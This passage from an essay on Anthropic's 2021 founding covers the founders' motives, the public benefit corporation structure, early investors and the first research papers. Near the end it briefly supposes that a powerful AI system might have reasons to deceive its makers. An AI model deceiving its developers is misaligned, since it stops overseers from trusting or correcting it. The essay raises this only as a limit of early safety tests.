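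The founders reply that scaling was part of their safety work. In the 2024 conversation, one of them said RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback. Another said the scaling research took place within Amodei's safety team, which believed good forecasts of AI progress would make people take the risks seriously. "The whole reason" is probably too strong, given how many people at OpenAI wanted bigger models for other purposes. But the explanation predates the split. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model that could have a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback.

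They also argue that some safety problems appear only in large models. Dario told the Future of Life Institute that a model with five billion parameters always gets three-digit addition wrong, while one with a hundred billion gets it right 70 or 80% of the time, even though the overall loss falls smoothly between the two sizes. If harmless abilities can arrive this suddenly, dangerous ones might too, and researchers would want to study such jumps before the models become more powerful. Daniela added that small models tend to give confused answers, while larger ones can give a false answer and repeatedly defend it.

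This is a good argument for doing safety research on large models, but a weaker one for founding Anthropic, because the group already had some of the largest models in the world at OpenAI. To justify leaving, they also needed to believe that they could not trust OpenAI to use the research properly.

They also reply that a careful company can change how its competitors behave. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". His favorite example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic published in 2023 and which sets stricter safety and security requirements for a model as it becomes more capable. He told Fridman that people at other companies used it to push for something similar, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish comparable frameworks within a year. Anthropic also gave up a possible head start when it held back Claude's release in 2022.

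The later record is less favorable. In 2022 Dario said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" and that Anthropic needed only models "reasonably close to state of the art". In June 2026 he told Chang, "We're very far ahead right now on model quality." Goldman reports that earlier that year Anthropic had changed its scaling policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a model merely because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the share-offering documents, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

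Each of these changes is defensible, since a company that stops alone may fall behind and lose its influence, and rivals might have reached the same point without Anthropic. But the founders have moved a long way from the restrained role they described in 2022, which is strong evidence against the claim that founding Anthropic slowed the race. It is weaker evidence about why they left, because people can sincerely want a safer race and still make it faster.

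### Rivalry and status

A less flattering explanation is that the Amodeis left because they had lost a power struggle or were tired of fighting one. Hagey's reporting gives this some support, since Dario's quarrels with Brockman and his quarrels over credit and titles had little to do with safety.

The makeup of the group also fits this reading. Daniela said at Stanford that she and Dario had managed all five other co-founders at OpenAI, and several of them had been friends for over a decade. When two managers fall out with their boss, people loyal to them may follow without sharing every grievance.

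But Hagey's evidence is mostly about the siblings and doesn't show why Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah left. It also includes disputes that are hard to explain by status alone, such as the one over selling AGI to governments, an idea that horrified Amodei. He had won his promotion a year before he resigned. The founders are now multibillionaires, but in December 2020 they were leaving a well-funded laboratory for a company with no product and no certain source of computing power. The risk they took doesn't rule out ambition, because running their own laboratory would have appealed to ambitious people.

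OpenAI's leaders did not publicly question the group's motives at the time. In a friendly announcement in December 2020, they made the split sound like a preference for research over products, though some managers reportedly suspected Amodei of using safety to gain power. Altman has since called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak", but those remarks were about its conduct in 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has come closer to the managers' suspicion by suggesting that Amodei wants to control the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie".

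Principle and rivalry are hard to separate here because the founders believed that a few executives might one day control an extremely powerful technology. On that view, whether Altman kept his word and who had the authority to overrule him were both safety questions. The same belief would also have made it easy for Amodei to mistake a personal grievance for a matter of principle.

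## How was Anthropic set up in 2021, and who did what at first?

When the seven founders met by video a few hours after resigning, they had no chips, no data and no settled name, according to Long's summary of Kevin Roose's reporting. By the end of May 2021 they had formed a company, recruited about a dozen former colleagues and raised $124 million, mostly out of public view.

That quiet start helps explain why sources disagree about when Anthropic began. The founders resigned in December 2020, and OpenAI announced their departure on December 29. They incorporated the company in Delaware in January 2021, apparently on the 26th, and introduced it to the public on May 28. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic gives May 2021 as the founding date, but that is when the company was announced. Lichtenberg writes that all seven quit OpenAI in January 2021, a month late. AFP's *Five things to know about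 Anthropic* (2026) says they left in December and launched the company four weeks later. Four weeks after OpenAI's announcement is January 26, which matches the apparent incorporation date.

### A laboratory of about 50 people

In a 2021 statement of his vision for the company, Dario Amodei described a research laboratory of about 50 people working on AI safety. According to QbitAI, the founders wanted to keep it small by hiring only exceptionally able people. They also estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion.

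The two figures are hard to reconcile. Fifty people was slightly fewer than OpenAI employed in 2017, but $10 billion was ten times what Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2019. A company that meant to build AGI would have needed to raise enormous sums, mostly to pay for computing power, and investors putting in that much would have expected products and revenue. Neither Long nor QbitAI explains how Amodei thought a small laboratory would manage this. He may have expected to do useful safety research without building AGI.

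Anthropic soon outgrew the plan. It had around 40 staff by the spring of 2022, about 160 by the summer of 2023 and several thousand by the summer of 2025. The cost estimate also looks low now. Lichtenberg reports that the company raised $45.7 billion in a single funding round in May and June 2026.

The founders first wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable at the start of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of machines that are smarter than people. In the fable, a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl to help with its work, and most of the birds fly off to search before they have worked out how to tame one. Someone had already registered the web address, according to QbitAI, so the founders chose "Anthropic", which means "relating to human beings".

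The newsletter Projects of AI gives a similar but more detailed account, in which the founders listed possible names in a shared spreadsheet, including Aligned AI, Generative, Sponge, Swan, Sloth and Sparrow Systems. "Anthropic" had the advantage that its web address was available, and somebody typed "We like the name it is good" beside it. The newsletter doesn't give a source for the spreadsheet, but its account matches Roose's reporting about Sparrow Systems.

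### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a kind of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC can pay dividends and sell shares like any other company, but its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, must name at least one public benefit to promote. Its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

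Anthropic's first known statement of purpose, in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version of the certificate up to 2024 refers instead to humanity's long-term benefit, and the company's 2026 share-offering documents use thewording "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained the current certificate and its past versions from the state of Delaware and wrote about them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The programmer Simon Willison later compared the wording (Willison, 2026).

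The change probably matters little in law, since both versions are very broad. "Cultural" and "technological" appear in the Delaware statute's list of the kinds of benefit a PBC may pursue, so the first version may partly reflect a lawyer's caution. The later wording is closer to how people worried about AI risk tend to talk. Willison doesn't say when in 2021 the company filed the first document or when it changed the text. Companies usually file a new certificate when they issue shares to large investors, so Anthropic may have changed the text at the time of its spring funding round.

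Anthropic was very likely a PBC from its first day. The earliest certificate Willison describes contains a public benefit, although he does not say outright that it is the original. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also calls organizing as a Delaware PBC the company's "first step" in designing its legal structure. According to the article, the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a form that committed the company to responsibility while letting investors make money.

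The legal duty is fairly weak. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least once every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report has to describe the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, and the results. The directors set those standards themselves, and the law doesn't require the company to hire an outside auditor or publish the report.

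Only shareholders can sue to make the directors balance the three interests, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In 2021 that left enforcement to the founders and perhaps a few large investors. For a company on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, so the 2026 offering greatly widened the group that could sue. Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win, because a court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something no person of sound judgment would approve.

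Members of the public cannot sue under these rules, even if the company harms the interests its directors are supposed to weigh. The law also sets no safety standard for AI and does not require Anthropic to test a model, delay a release or stop training. Anthropic's stated purpose involves developing advanced AI, so a board that chose to move faster could argue that it was serving that purpose, provided it believed it was acting responsibly.

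Experts made similar criticisms when the company prepared to sell shares. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that they think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

PBC status protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. A PBC's directors can weigh other interests against the price, so they can turn down money for the sake of safety, but it would be difficult to force them to.

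When the group left, OpenAI's formal structure was stricter than the one Anthropic adopted. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm, investors' returns were capped, and the arm's duty to OpenAI's charter came before any duty to make money. Investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, and state attorneys general could intervene if the charity strayed from its purpose. Anthropic did not cap investors' returns, and its directors had to balance the mission against profit rather than put the mission first.

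The founders thus left a company with a stronger legal commitment to its mission than their new one had. They had some reason to think the difference was smaller than it looked. Amodei believed OpenAI's leaders had let a commercial contract undermine the charter despite the nonprofit's control, and he may have concluded that the people in charge mattered more than the legal form. An ordinary class of shares was also easier to sell to investors. But the PBC form alone did little to stop Anthropic's leaders from giving way to the same commercial pressure.

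Anthropic later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The founders have held 50.1% of the vote since the 2026 offering, but that vote does not apply to the directors the trust elects.

### The first investors

Anthropic introduced itself in a short announcement, *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (2021). The $124 million was a Series A, a young company's first large round of investment. According to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*, it was 6.5 times the size of an average Series A. Anthropic had not yet published any research, so it cited its staff's earlier work, including GPT-3, the scaling laws and learning from human preferences. It said it would spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing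 power.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led the round. He had spent much of the previous decade funding work on threats to human survival. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute, which study or campaign about such threats, and he had been an early investor in DeepMind. He associated with effective altruists and funded many of the same groups they did.

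Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, had the closest ties to effective altruism. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy and advised Moskovitz on his giving, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Few other new companies could have reached Moskovitz so easily, but this does not show that his investment was improper, because he had cared about AI risk for years.

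The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charitable funder now called Polaris Ventures, also had roots in effective altruism and was particularly concerned with preventing suffering in the distant future. Any links James McClave had to the movement are much less well documented. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, was not an effective altruist. His interest in AI had more to do with national security and American competition with China, and he had just chaired a US government commission on the subject.

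The announcement includes unnamed "others" among the investors and doesn't give the amount each put in, so the movement's share of the money is unknown. But at least three of the five named backers had been worried about advanced AI long before they could invest in Anthropic. Such investors were more likely than an ordinary venture capital firm to accept a company with no immediate plans for a product, and they had a reason to fund it even if they expected a poor return.

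Anthropic's connection to effective altruism continued in 2022, when it announced a second round and again listed Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, and Sam Bankman-Fried led it. He was then one of the movement's most prominent donors, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. Because so much of the money came from one donor, Anthropic's early dependence on the movement was riskier than it would have seemed in 2021.

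The founders' stakes became public only with the 2026 filing. Lichtenberg's table shows that each of the seven held between 232 million and 244 million shares on September 30, 2026, or about 1.4% of the company. Tom Brown had the most and Sam McCandlish the fewest. Dario Amodei had the sixth most, but he would have had the most if the 4.6 million shares he had put into charitable funds were counted.

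Founders often divide a company unequally, with the chief executive taking the largest share. The simplest explanation for these figures is that the seven agreed on equal shares at or near the beginning, and that later sales, gifts and pay produced the small differences. The table doesn't establish this, because it shows holdings more than five years later and leaves out Benjamin Mann. If the split was equal, the Amodeis did not use their leading position to take more of the company, which is weak evidence against the idea that they left mainly for personal gain.

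### Who did what

Only the Amodeis have clearly recorded titles from 2021, in the May announcement. Lichtenberg lists the others' 2026 positions, such as chief compute officer for Brown and chief architect for McCandlish, but a laboratory of a few dozen people may not have had such posts. Research papers are better evidence of what the others did at first, though they don't give job titles.

Anthropic published its first two large papers in December 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* is about making language models behave well, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* is about how they work internally. The table below also draws on *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, an August 2021 paper by Clark and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, an April 2022 paper with a detailed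 statement of contributions.

| Person | Earliest recorded role or work | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Anthropic, May 28, 2021 |
| Daniela Amodei | President | Anthropic, May 28, 2021 |
| Jack Clark | No early title found; research on AI policy | *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, August 2021 |
| Jared Kaplan | No early title found; last-named author, usually the senior researcher's place | *A General Language Assistant*, December 2021 |
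| Chris Olah | No early title found; interpretability research, as last-named author and contact for the paper | *A Mathematical Framework*, December 2021 |
| Sam McCandlish | No early title found; one of the leaders of model training | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, April 2022 |
| Tom Brown | No early title found; work on model training | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, April 2022 |
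| Benjamin Mann (not one of the official seven) | No early title found; core contributor to research infrastructure | *A Mathematical Framework*, December 2021 |

Most of the founders seem to have continued the work they had done at OpenAI. Clark still worked on policy and Olah on interpretability, while Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann went back to building and studying large language models. This must have saved the company a good deal of time, because the people who had trained GPT-3 already knew how to organize such a project.

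Anthropic also hired people from outside OpenAI. Nelson Elhage, who is listed first on the interpretability paper, was a software engineer who had worked at Stripe, as had Daniela Amodei. The two December papers have 25 authors between them, not including Daniela, so at least 26 people had worked for or with the company by the end of its first year.

### The first research

In its May announcement, Anthropic said it would work on making large models more reliable, understanding them, and using human feedback. Daniela told Tech Brew that the team would focus on research for the next few months and hoped to have more to share later in the year. The papers Anthropic published in December were in line with that plan.

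For *A General Language Assistant*, the researchers trained models with up to 52 billion parameters, a little under a third of GPT-3's size, and looked for simple ways to turn a text predictor into an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". One method was to put about 4,600 words of invented conversations, in which an assistant behaved well, before the user's question. The model tended to continue in the same manner, and larger models benefited more. The researchers then trained models to act as though they had read those conversations, so that the text would not take up space in the input each time.

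They also tried teaching a model what people prefer, either by having it imitate good answers or by having it rank answers from better to worse. Ranking worked much better when answers varied by degree, and its advantage grew with model size. When answers were simply right or wrong, the two methods performed about the same. The result helped prepare for RLHF, which relies on this kind of ranking.

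These findings gave limited support to the founders' belief that larger models would be easier to make safe as well as more capable. The tests mostly measured whether a model gave better answers to fairly ordinary requests, and could not show how a much more powerful system would behave if it had reasons to deceive its makers.

*A Mathematical Framework* examined a smaller problem in greater depth. It studied simplified versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, with no more than two layers. It focused on "attention heads", which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A model with no attention layers can only learn which word tends to follow another, while a model with one can also use a word from further back to guess the next.

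In a model with two layers, attention heads can work together. One head records which word came before each word in the text. A second looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If an unusual surname has appeared once after "Professor", the model can guess it the next time "Professor" comes up, even if the name was never in its training data. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" called the second kind "induction heads" and suggested that they might help to explain how larger models learn from examples in a prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 surprising. It showed the mechanism only in very small models, which lacked the layers that hold most of a normal transformer's parameters.
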